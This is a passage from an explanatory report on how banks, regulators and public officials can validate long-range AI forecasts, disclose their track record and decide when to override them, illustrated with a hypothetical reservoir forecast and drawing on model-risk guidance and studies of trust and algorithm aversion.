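The official could ask the AI system to do the same for water demand. It would describe a few possible futures for the region, give each one a probability and a range of demand in 2046, and do the same for 2028. The 2046 probabilities may be no better than guesses, but people can only score them in 2046 if someone records them now.

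## What do model risk and accounting rules require when outcomes arrive late?

Banks regularly act on forecasts that nobody can fully check for years. A bank that makes a ten-year loan must estimate the borrower's chance of default at the start, but it may not know whether the borrower will default until the loan ends. US bank supervisors encourage other checks in the meantime, and US accounting rules limit how far ahead a lender can rely on its economic forecast. Both approaches also apply to AI forecasts, though less well to a single twenty-year forecast like the reservoir's.

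### What supervisors asked for from 2011

Model risk is the danger of losses or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk that bankers call SR 11-7. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how many investments could go bad together, and too few people challenged those models.

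According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, supervisors wanted banks to validate a model by checking that it was soundly built, continuing to monitor it, and comparing its forecasts with outcomes. Supervisors also wanted "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who are independent of the model's builders and have the influence to get it changed.

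Suppose a bank asks an AI system about a ten-year loan to a property developer, and the system gives a 10% chance of default. The bank can check some of the system's design today. A reviewer can check whether the forecast starts from the default rate of similar borrowers, how much it changes if interest rates rise by two points, and whether it is consistent with the system's five-year forecast. With a random forest, the reviewer can also trace the forecast back to past loans. An LLM forecaster gives written reasons instead, but Eliseev and Seleznev showed in their tests that these reasons can be misleading.

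The bank can also start monitoring on the first day by watching for changes in the input data, asking the same question repeatedly to see how much the answer varies, and scoring the system on loans that end soon. But developers replace language models so often that over ten years the bank would be monitoring a series of different models.

SR 11-7 told banks to backtest models with long forecast horizons. Because the data for those backtests take years to arrive, it also told banks to test the models over shorter periods and to start using early-warning measures soon after introducing a model.

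That advice works fairly well for a bank with many loans. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 1% chance of default in the first year, the bank should expect about ten defaults. If the model were accurate and the loans were independent, there would be only about a 0.3% chance of 20 or more defaults. Real borrowers share the same economy, so 20 defaults would be weaker evidence against the model, but still a good reason to re-examine it. The official with the reservoir has only one region and can't run this test. Even for the bank, first-year results reveal little about whether a model will go wrong in year eight, and a backtest of an LLM forecaster may suffer from leakage.

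Effective challenge is probably the most useful check for a ten-year forecast, because a knowledgeable critic can find a mistake without knowing the outcome. According to Orrick, the 2011 guidance made it depend on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers of an AI forecast also need a different source of information. Even an independent department would add little by checking the forecast with another company's language model, because the two models would probably share many mistakes, as the models in Spiro's study did.

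### What replaced it in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. Orrick adds that banks, especially small ones, had complained that supervisors applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended.

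The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the three parts of validation and the idea of effective challenge. Under it, banks should match their effort to each model's risk. That risk depends on the model's complexity, assumptions and data, which make up its inherent risk, and on its materiality, meaning how much depends on the model and what the bank uses it for. A complicated model that helps staff write a newsletter may need little more than monitoring, while a simple one that sets the terms of every mortgage should get a thorough review.

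The agencies dropped much of the detail on how to validate a model, including the discussion of early-warning measures, and did not replace the old advice on long horizons. But several of the remaining principles apply well when outcomes arrive late.

The agencies warn that using a model beyond its original purpose adds uncertainty, and suggest that a bank first do further analysis and review its existing controls. Asking an AI system for a ten-year forecast when it has been scored only on three-month forecasts is arguably a new use, even if the question is worded the same way. Under this principle, a good three-month record would justify starting the further analysis but would not replace it.

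The agencies also accept that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validation is finished, for example because of an urgent business need. They suggest that the bank then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. They seem to have had a temporary gap in mind. A twenty-year forecast can't be fully compared with outcomes until long after the decision, so the limits have to stay in place too. The official could use the AI's 6% to help set how much the region spends on designing the reservoir, for instance, but not as the only basis for deciding whether to build it.

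Banks should also consider risk across all their models, including those that share data, methods or assumptions. One popular language model could influence a bank's forecasts for mortgages, company loans and the whole economy, so a mistake about interest rates could affect all three at once.

A bank that buys a model may never see its code or training data. The agencies say their principles still apply, and suggest that the bank study the model's design as far as it can and keep comparing its results with actual outcomes. A bank that uses an LLM to forecast ten years ahead may be able to do little of either.

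The guidance has less force than the old version. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or behave unsafely. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion. That figure came from the FDIC when it adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017, and the 2011 text named no amount, as the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) points out.

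### Should the guidance have left out generative AI?

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces new content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and tell banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so it would apply to a random forest like the Czech National Bank's if a US bank used one, but not to an LLM forecaster. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a hybrid in which a language model reads the news and a statistical model produces the forecast, because the agencies don't define generative AI.

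There is a good case for the exclusion. American Banker's article says SR 11-7 suited predictable statistical models, and that applying it rigidly to language models was creating legal uncertainty and slowing careful adoption. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and its developer may change it without the bank's involvement. If a bank took four months to validate a model that lasted a year, it would have only eight months left to use it.

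The same article criticizes the agencies for removing a framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI and who challenges the results, and the bank has to guess which answers they will accept. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) supports this, reporting that federal examiners now ask about AI governance, outside suppliers and "kill switches" in routine examinations. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* also argues that banks still have to address the risks.

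The critics are right that banks lack guidance, but the footnote changes less than it seems to. A bank that ignores the guidance for an ordinary statistical model won't face criticism for that alone either, and the rule against unsafe practices applies to every model. Banks mainly lose a shared idea of good practice for the systems whose long-range errors are least understood.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk generally and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned in July. The request doesn't appear in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, or its *2026 News Releases* (2026), which runs to 4 December,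 so its questions remain unknown.

Other authorities have started to fill the gap. In September the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions and risk tiers for inspecting AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal exclusion (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

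On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, its power to act and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

This is a sensible way to classify AI forecasts too, because a forecast that triggers a purchase deserves more checks than one that only informs a committee. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists factors that a bank could consider, such as whether it can reverse a decision. The list omits how long an error would take to show, which matters almost as much. A bank that discovers a mistake after eight years,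 rather than within a month, may have made bad loans for all eight. Morrison Foerster also stresses that the framework sets no enforceable standards for banks, so they now know more about what examiners may ask, but not about what would satisfy them.

### The Bank of England's alternative

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its own principles in 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23. They took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The principles cover all of these banks' models, including those unrelated to capital.

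Under the five principles, a bank should identify and classify its models, govern them, develop and use them carefully, validate them independently, and have ways to limit the damage from their faults, such as post-model adjustments (human corrections to a model's output). It should also name a senior manager responsible for the whole system.

Banks sort their models into tiers by materiality and complexity, and scrutinize the higher tiers more. SS1/23 covers AI models but has no separate principle for them. It addresses AI mainly through the tiering, since a model counts as more complex if it is hard to explain or uses unstructured data, such as text. An LLM forecaster that influences large loans would therefore tend to fall in a high tier.

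| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 | SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | April 2011 to April 2026 | Since April 2026 | Since May 2024 |
| Which banks | US banks generally | Mainly US banks above $30 billion in assets | UK banks that use their own models for capital |
| If a bank falls short | Supervisors could criticise it | No criticism for that alone | Supervisors can press it to improve |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Left out | No exclusion |

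The British approach is better suited to AI forecasts, because it calls for more attention to the hardest models without waiting for separate rules. But it doesn't solve the problem of late outcomes. Under SS1/23, the use of an unvalidated model should be a temporary exception, and a twenty-year forecast can't meet that condition if validation means comparing it with the outcome. A bank would have to rely on the other checks and say clearly that it hasn't made this comparison.

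### How the credit-loss rule limits forecasts

During the financial crisis, US accounting rules let banks wait until a loss was probable before recording it, and many people blamed the rules for making banks recognise losses too late. In 2016 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the country's accounting standards, replaced them with the "current expected credit losses" (CECL) method. A lender now estimates the losses over a loan's whole life as soon as it makes the loan, and sets aside an allowance to cover them. The OCC reissued its examiners' booklet on these allowances in July 2026 (OCC, *Allowances for Credit Losses*, 2026).

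The lender has to forecast the economy only for a "reasonable and supportable" period, not for the loan's whole life. It chooses the length of this period and has to justify it. Large banks often use about two years. For later years, the lender goes back to its historical loss rates, immediately or gradually. It may adjust these rates because today's borrowers differ from past ones, but not because it expects a better or worse economy in those years.

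Suppose a bank has $100 million of ten-year loans on office buildings, which the borrowers will repay at the end of the term. In the past, such loans have lost 0.5% of the original amount each year. An AI system predicts that demand for offices will stay low, so it forecasts losses of 2% a year for all ten years. If the bank uses the forecast for the first two years and the historical rate for the other eight, its loss allowance is 2 × $2 million + 8 × $0.5 million = $8 million. The table compares this with other methods.

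| How the bank uses the AI forecast | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Not at all | $5 million |
| For two years, then history immediately | $8 million |
| For two years, then a gradual return over years three and four | $9.5 million |
| With a weight that fades by about 5% a year | $16.5 million |
| For all ten years | $20 million |

CECL is in effect a rule for setting the reliability weight. The weight is 1 during the forecast period and 0 afterwards, or it falls in steps (here to two-thirds and then one-third) if the lender returns gradually to historical loss information. The fading weight comes from *When Decay Meets Stakes*, and CECL would not normally produce it.

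The allowance depends heavily on the length of the forecast period, and CECL gives no formula for choosing it. If the bank thought the AI system's record justified only six months, the allowance would fall to $5.75 million. The record of an LLM forecaster scored over a few months supports a six-month period better than a two-year one, but a bank might reasonably use a longer period if it has other evidence, such as economists' forecasts for the second year.

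Such a cut-off is useful for AI forecasts because it stops an impressive-looking figure for year nine from affecting the accounts. The historical rate is also a sensible fallback when it comes from thousands of similar loans.

Lenders can also correct their allowances, because they recalculate them every quarter. By year six, the bank will be forecasting year seven with years of new evidence about offices. The main danger is that it keeps making bad loans in the meantime. The official with the reservoir can't make such corrections once the dam is built. A cut-off that works for a revisable estimate may therefore work badly for a permanent commitment.

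The rule fails when history is a poor guide. If the AI system is right about offices, the loans will lose $20 million, but the bank that returned to history after two years will have set aside only $8 million at the start. Its historical rate came from a time when more people worked in offices. A forecast could be most useful during a structural break like this.

Lenders also have to choose which historical period to use. If the 0.5% came from a calm decade and a longer record that included a crisis gave 1%, using the longer record would raise the two-year method's allowance from $8 million to $12 million, a change as large as many disagreements about the forecast would cause.

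Some risks have no useful history. AI has never caused a catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's population, so applying the CECL method to the AIRO dashboard would mean accepting its forecasts for a short period and then reverting to the historical rate, which is zero. For such risks, an institution needs a different fallback, such as a range of expert estimates.

For AI forecasts, a gradual return to the base rate is safer than a sudden one. Letting reviewers depart from the base rate in later years would also help, if they can name a specific break from past patterns and show evidence that it has started. This exception would weaken the rule's protection against wishful forecasts, so people outside the lending team should be able to check the evidence.

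### What applies outside banking

Outside banking, companies and governments have no general equivalent of SR 11-7, but some narrower rules affect long forecasts. International accounting standard IAS 36, which many companies outside the United States follow, applies when a company tests whether an asset is still worth the value in its accounts. Managers can normally use detailed forecasts of the asset's income for at most five years. Beyond that, they have to assume steady or declining growth, usually no faster than the market's long-term average, unless they can justify something else. They should also look at why past forecasts missed. These rules limit how an AI forecast can affect the accounts, but they don't stop managers from relying on the same forecast when they decide to build a factory.

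Water companies in England face a problem closer to the official's. By law they must prepare plans at least every five years that look at least 25 years ahead, and review them every year. They also plan some spare capacity in case their forecasts of supply and demand are wrong. The yearly reviews let them compare early forecasts with actual demand, but no rule requires a separate validation of an AI system that helped produce the forecasts.

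The UK Treasury's Aqua Book sets out how central government should check the analysis behind its decisions. It followed a failure in 2012, when the government chose a company to run trains on the west coast main line for more than a decade. Virgin, the losing bidder, went to court, and officials then found errors in how they had handled inflation and passenger numbers. The government cancelled the competition at a cost of about £50 million. These errors surfaced without a decade's wait because a well-informed opponent had a strong reason to look for them. The government afterwards asked departments to list their most important models and name someone responsible for each. But the Aqua Book is only guidance, and a department can follow it without ever scoring a long-range forecast.

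An April 2025 White House memo told federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. A forecast that only informs a planner could easily fall outside this definition. The EU's AI Act will place its strictest duties on a list of uses, such as judging whether people are creditworthy, and long-range forecasting as such isn't on the list.

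The official with the reservoir may therefore have no legal duty to validate the 6% forecast. They could still require validation by assigning it to a named engineer who had no part in choosing the AI system. The engineer would need time to examine the forecast and the authority to keep it out of the minister's papers until the developer has answered the engineer's objections.

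## What should be disclosed with an AI forecast?

When the official sends the 6% forecast to the minister, the official should also say that nobody has scored the system's forecasts for events more than a few months ahead. The other details to disclose depend on who will read the forecast.

A minister using an AI forecast to decide whether to build a reservoir needs to know how far off the forecast could be and which assumptions would change it if they were wrong. An auditor who reviews the decision in 2035, perhaps after a shortage, needs the exact question the model was given and the model version to judge whether relying on the forecast was reasonable at the time. Families whose valley the reservoir would flood need to know that an AI forecast influenced the decision, who is responsible for relying on it, and how to object.

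### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists both have conventions for stating how likely an event is separately from how good the evidence is.

American intelligence agencies follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. It divides probabilities into seven named bands. Analysts also state how confident they are in the basis for a judgment, given their sources, their reasoning and how well they understand the topic. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. This rule is sensible because a reader could easily take "low confidence that a shortage is very unlikely" to mean that a shortage is fairly likely.

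The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a stricter convention. Under its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), scientists should rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Where possible, they combine these ratings into one of five confidence levels. They should normally give a probability only if their confidence is high or very high.

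The table shows how each convention would probably treat the AIRO dashboard's 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050.

| | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Term for 6% | "Very unlikely" (5–20%) | "Very unlikely" (0–10%) |
| Rating of the evidence | Low confidence | Limited evidence, low or medium agreement |
| Would the report give a probability? | Yes, with the confidence level in a separate sentence | Probably not |

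The intelligence convention suits AI forecasts better in one respect, because if the official leaves out the 6%, the minister can't compare it with the threshold for acting and nobody can score it later. But "low confidence" is vague. ICD 203 doesn't define confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University reports that agencies use them inconsistently. The official could instead write that the system gives a 6% chance of a shortage by 2046 and add, in a separate sentence, that nobody has scored its forecasts beyond six months.

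The forecast should include the number even if it also uses a verbal term. A forecast of 40% is "unlikely" under ICD 203 but "about as likely as not" under the IPCC scale. The IPCC's "very unlikely" covers both 1% and 9%, so an official whose threshold for acting is 5% could not tell from the term whether to act.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. If an AI system returns 50% because it found almost no evidence, the forecast should include a note explaining that.

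### A record for each forecast

Wang and Qin (2026), in *From speed to trust*, propose standard labels and "model cards" (short descriptions of a model) for AI weather forecasts. A twenty-year forecast also needs its own record, because much of what matters depends on the question being forecast. The table shows an example record for the reservoir, with invented figures.

| Item | Entry | Why include it |
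|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Forecaster A, version 3.2, with web search. A final step squares the odds, which turned a raw 20% into 6%. | The next version may be better or worse |
| Date | 1 December 2026 | Nobody should blame the forecast for missing later news |
| Exact question | Will the region's average daily demand exceed 100 million litres in any year from 2027 to 2046? | "Shortage" can mean several things |
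| Resolved forecasts by horizon | 900 at up to one month, 310 at one to three months, 30 at three to six months | A total of 1,240 would hide how few are long |
| Longest tested horizon | Six months | This forecast looks forty times as far ahead |
| Base rate | 10% (8 of 80 similar regions over twenty years) | It shows how far the system moved from history |
| Spread | Five runs gave 4% to 9%. Three other models gave 3%, 8% and 15%. | Someone could have picked the most convenient answer |
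| Assumptions | Water use per person keeps falling. If it stops falling, the forecast is 40%. | Engineers can check them |
| Human adjustments | None to the figure. An engineer reworded the question after a first version gave 11%. | Staff can change the answer without touching the number |
| Supplier and payer | The developer charged a fixed fee. The water company paid, and would profit from building the reservoir. | It shows which answer they might prefer |

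The first entry should describe the whole system, including the software built around the language model. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 papers on AI benchmarks, some of which omitted this software. Here the software changed the forecast from 20% to 6%, so an auditor would learn little from the language model's name alone.

The wording of the question matters just as much. The question is about average demand over a year, so the forecast could turn out right even if the region ran short every August, and a minister worried about dry summers needs a different forecast.

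Each count of resolved forecasts should come with a Brier score and the score from always predicting the base rate on the same questions.

The entry on assumptions lets the engineers test the system's reasoning. If the chance of a shortage is 6% overall but 40% when water use stops falling, the forecast implies at most a 15% chance that water use stops falling, because 15% of 40% is already 6%. Engineers who put that chance at 50% then know that they disagree with the forecast about future water use.

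AIRO shows how a forecast changes under a different assumption about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the models' forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed faster AI progress over the next six months than it had predicted. Readers who expect faster progress than the models predicted can see roughly how much that raises the forecast.

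Advisers may also have an incentive to change the figure before passing it on. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser whose client may also consult a chatbot. Suppose the official's own forecast is 6%, and the official expects the minister's chatbot to give 2% and the minister to average the two figures. The official could report 10% so that the minister ends up at 6%. But if the minister never asks the chatbot, they are left with 10%. The record should therefore keep the original forecast next to any adjusted one.

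Disclosing who paid for the forecast helps the official interpret it. The water company would gain from a high forecast, so its payment is no reason to distrust a low one. If the forecast had instead been 30%, the official would have reason to examine it more closely.

### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Experiments suggest that giving a forecast's uncertainty as a numerical range does little harm to people's trust in it, though officials may fear otherwise, and that a vague warning does more harm.

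van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short texts containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and others read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, a scale on which 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

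Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and the verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The range hardly changed trust in the people behind the number, while the warning lowered it by 0.21. A later test of a range in a live BBC News article on unemployment found no significant loss of trust among 1,531 readers.

Averages can hide disagreement, however. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier studies in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

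Most of these figures described the present. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 2,309 British adults that included a forecast. Some participants read that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Adding a range had no significant effect on trust, for either current or future figures. A verbal warning lowered trust in the number by 0.25 standard deviations. The forecast covered only one week, so the result may not apply to the reservoir's twenty-year forecast.

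It is also unclear whether readers notice how wide a range is. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, and this barely changed how uncertain participants thought the figure was. A minister might therefore react to a range of 5–7% much as they would to 1–30%. The official should state what the range means for the decision, for example that the top of the range would justify building and the bottom would not.

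The research closest to the official's problem examines how people respond when told the quality of the evidence. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,140 Americans saw a graphic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Participants told that the evidence was of low quality trusted the information less than those told nothing about its quality, by 0.25 standard deviations. But those told nothing responded much like those told that the quality was high.

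If the same is true of forecasts, a minister who hears nothing about the track record will tend to assume it is good, so omitting the record would mislead them. The loss of trust after a warning is no reason to withhold it, because forecasts without a long record deserve less trust.

Telling people that evidence is weak doesn't ensure that they understand this. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, tested summaries of a study on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. Without a statement of the uncertainty, 21% of Americans and 42% of Norwegians correctly understood how uncertain the benefit was. A plain-language statement raised those shares to 37% and 53%.

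Admitting uncertainty may also protect trust later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which people learned that a vaccine worked less well than a government representative had first said. Trust fell less among those who had been told from the start that the figure was uncertain. Some of a developer's twenty-year forecasts will be wrong, so the developer has a similar reason to disclose their uncertainty when it issues them.

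### How people react to an AI label

The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* describes a survey of more than 6,000 British adults. About 80% said they would be confident making decisions with physics-based weather forecasts, but only about 40% said the same of possible future AI forecasts. The survey measured opinion rather than accuracy, and respondents were judging a product the Met Office did not yet offer.

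Labels on written material have smaller effects. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. Half saw a note saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale but didn't change support for the policy. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, reports that, among more than 1,500 Americans, policy messages were just as persuasive with an AI label as with one crediting a human expert.

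The effect on trust in an organisation can be larger. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, according to Verdict. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, and that clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. In another University of Arizona article, the researchers say their findings suggest that trust falls even further if people don't disclose their use of AI and someone else exposes it.

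*Label Over Logic?* (2026) also gives little support for leaving the label off. Readers' average trust in a commenter was lowest with no label, at 2.83, compared with 2.93 for "AI", 3.06 for "AI+Human", 3.39 for "Human+AI" and 3.69 for "Human". Putting the human first seems to increase trust, so an institution has a reason to exaggerate how much its staff contributed. The disclosure record should therefore state what people actually changed, which also matters for override logs.

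A forecast's writing style may matter more than its label. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), 285 people rated advice that gave the same facts and recommendations in different styles. They preferred the financial-planner style to the AI style, even when neither was labeled. A developer could therefore gain trust by training a system to write like an experienced engineer, without improving its forecasts.

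What people say about AI may also differ from what they do. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people play a city manager forecasting figures for a town. When the participants received advice from two AI sources, they gave their own first estimates only about a third of the weight. The experiment was small, but it suggests that labelling a forecast as AI-generated will not by itself stop a minister from relying heavily on it.

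### What the rules require

Existing rules cover parts of the record. British central government departments must list in a public register any algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, and explain what each tool does, who supplied it and how staff use it. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and the Netherlands has a national register of algorithms. Residents can use these registers to find out that a system exists, but the entries describe tools, not individual forecasts. A reader could learn that a ministry uses Forecaster A without learning that it gave 6% for the reservoir.

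The Aqua Book, Britain's guidance on government analysis, calls for analysts to document their assumptions and explain the uncertainty in their results to the people who commissioned them.

The EU's AI Act requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry that put the 6% in a report written and checked by its own staff would probably not need a label.

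American securities law has the most developed approach to forecasts. A 1995 law can protect a listed company from private lawsuits over a wrong forecast if the company identifies the forecast as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements". These must name important factors that could make the outcome differ from the forecast. A warning that AI can make mistakes would do this poorly. A company would do better to disclose, for example, that nobody had tested its sales model beyond six months.

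The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, encourages companies to disclose the main assumptions behind their projections. It suggests they consider reporting how accurate their earlier projections were. In 2024 it adopted stricter rules for companies that go public by merging with a listed shell company, requiring them to disclose who prepared a projection and for what purpose.

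These rules generally don't require an institution to report how many of a system's forecasts have resolved at each horizon. An official who wants that figure will have to require it in the contract with the developer.

### Blame, secrets and unread pages

A disclosure can become a way to avoid blame. If the forecast fails, the developer can cite the warning, and the official can blame the developer. Attaching the same warning to every forecast makes this easy and gives the reader no useful information. The record is harder to misuse because its entries differ between forecasts. For a forecast two months ahead, Forecaster A could show 310 resolved forecasts at a similar horizon and would need no special warning. The record should also name the person who chose to rely on the forecast and state how much weight they gave it. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce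 the risk of being wrong, and officials should hold developers to the same standard.

A better objection to disclosure is that some details need to stay secret. A developer may not want competitors to see its instructions to the model, and a region that publishes its plans for a valley may push up the price of land there. But a count of resolved forecasts by horizon reveals no trade secret. The official can give sensitive details to an auditor in confidence and publish the rest, with a note of what is missing and when it will become public. If a developer refuses to show its record even to an auditor, the official has good reason to put little weight on the forecast.

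A disclosure record is most likely to fail because nobody reads it. Company filings often contain pages of standard warnings that few investors study. Length may also reduce trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that trust fell when a news article carried a detailed note on how journalists had used AI, but not when the note was a single line. About two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed note, and most of the others wanted the option of seeing more.

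The official could therefore put two sentences on the first page, one giving the forecast and one giving the longest horizon at which the system has been tested. The full record can follow for the auditor and anyone else who wants it. Before sending the papers, the official could show those two sentences to a few colleagues from other departments and ask how well tested the 6% is. If most of them think the system has a good record at twenty years, the wording needs more work.

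## When should people override an AI forecast?

The region's water engineers think the 6% forecast for the reservoir is far too low. They should override it (replace or adjust it) only if they can name an error in the forecast or relevant information the AI system lacked. Studies of companies show that people adjust forecasts far too often, although their largest adjustments tend to help. Researchers in those studies could soon compare each adjustment with what happened, but nobody can do that for a twenty-year forecast until 2046.

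### What happens when companies adjust forecasts

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies based in Britain. Software produced each forecast, and staff could then change it. Staff changed 75% of the forecasts on average, and 91% at a food manufacturer.

At the three companies that weren't retailers, the changes reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 percentage points. Large changes usually made forecasts more accurate, while small ones made little difference or made them slightly worse. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that making a large change takes courage, so people do it only when they have good information, such as news of a coming promotion.

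Staff did much better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it. More than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction. For example, if the software forecasts sales of 600, a planner raises this to 650 and the company sells 580, the error grows from 20 to 70. If the companies had allowed only decreases, the adjustments would have reduced the error by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. A later analysis by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) also suggests the staff were too optimistic.

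An optimistic sales team expects high sales, and water engineers who want to build a reservoir may similarly be biased towards forecasting high demand. An official should therefore be more suspicious of an override that favours what the person making it already wanted.

At the fourth company, a retailer, the average error roughly doubled when staff raised forecasts, from 32% to 65%. They were often estimating how much stock they needed to keep shelves from running empty, which is more than the most likely sales. An engineer could make the same mistake by raising a forecast from 6% to 15% because a shortage would be terrible. The official would then count the damage twice, once in the probability and again when comparing the cost of the reservoir with the loss it would prevent.

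Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, measured how overrides affected profit at a car-parts retailer. Merchants wanted to keep about 4,400 parts that software recommended removing from stores. For each part, the retailer followed the software in about 15% of stores, chosen at random, and the merchants in the rest. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

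However, the merchants did better than the software on parts whose sales were still growing. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) points out that such products have little sales history. The merchants may therefore have known things that weren't yet in the data. A twenty-year forecast also goes beyond the data, but the merchants' success only weakly supports the engineers, who have no track record at that horizon either.

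### Why people abandon algorithms

People tend to lose trust in an algorithm once they see it make mistakes, even if they make larger ones themselves. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies, some of which involved predicting how well business students would do. Participants chose whether to earn money based on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. The model was more accurate in every study, but participants who had watched it make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat a person. Seeing people make larger errors reduced participants' confidence in people much less.

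An official could therefore reject the AI system's reservoir forecast for 2046 because its month-ahead rainfall forecast was badly wrong. People remember that kind of mistake, but it is only weak evidence about the 2046 forecast.

People can also trust a model too much. Participants who had seen no results mostly chose the model. If a system made only twenty-year forecasts, most officials would never see one fail during their careers, so they could keep trusting it without evidence that it was reliable.

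People accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can change its forecasts a little. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants forecast students' test results as percentiles and learned that a model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, with 816 people, the size of the permitted change had little effect on how many chose the model.

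| Largest permitted change | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

The participants who could change the forecasts were also more accurate, because more of them used the better forecaster. In the reservoir case, nobody knows which forecaster is better, so letting an official change a forecast from 6% to 7% might only make them more comfortable with a forecast they should doubt more.

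### People working with language models

Language models can help people forecast. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. People given either of two advanced assistants were 24–28% more accurate than those given a weaker model that made no numerical forecasts. One of the advanced assistants helped even though the researchers had designed it to be overconfident.

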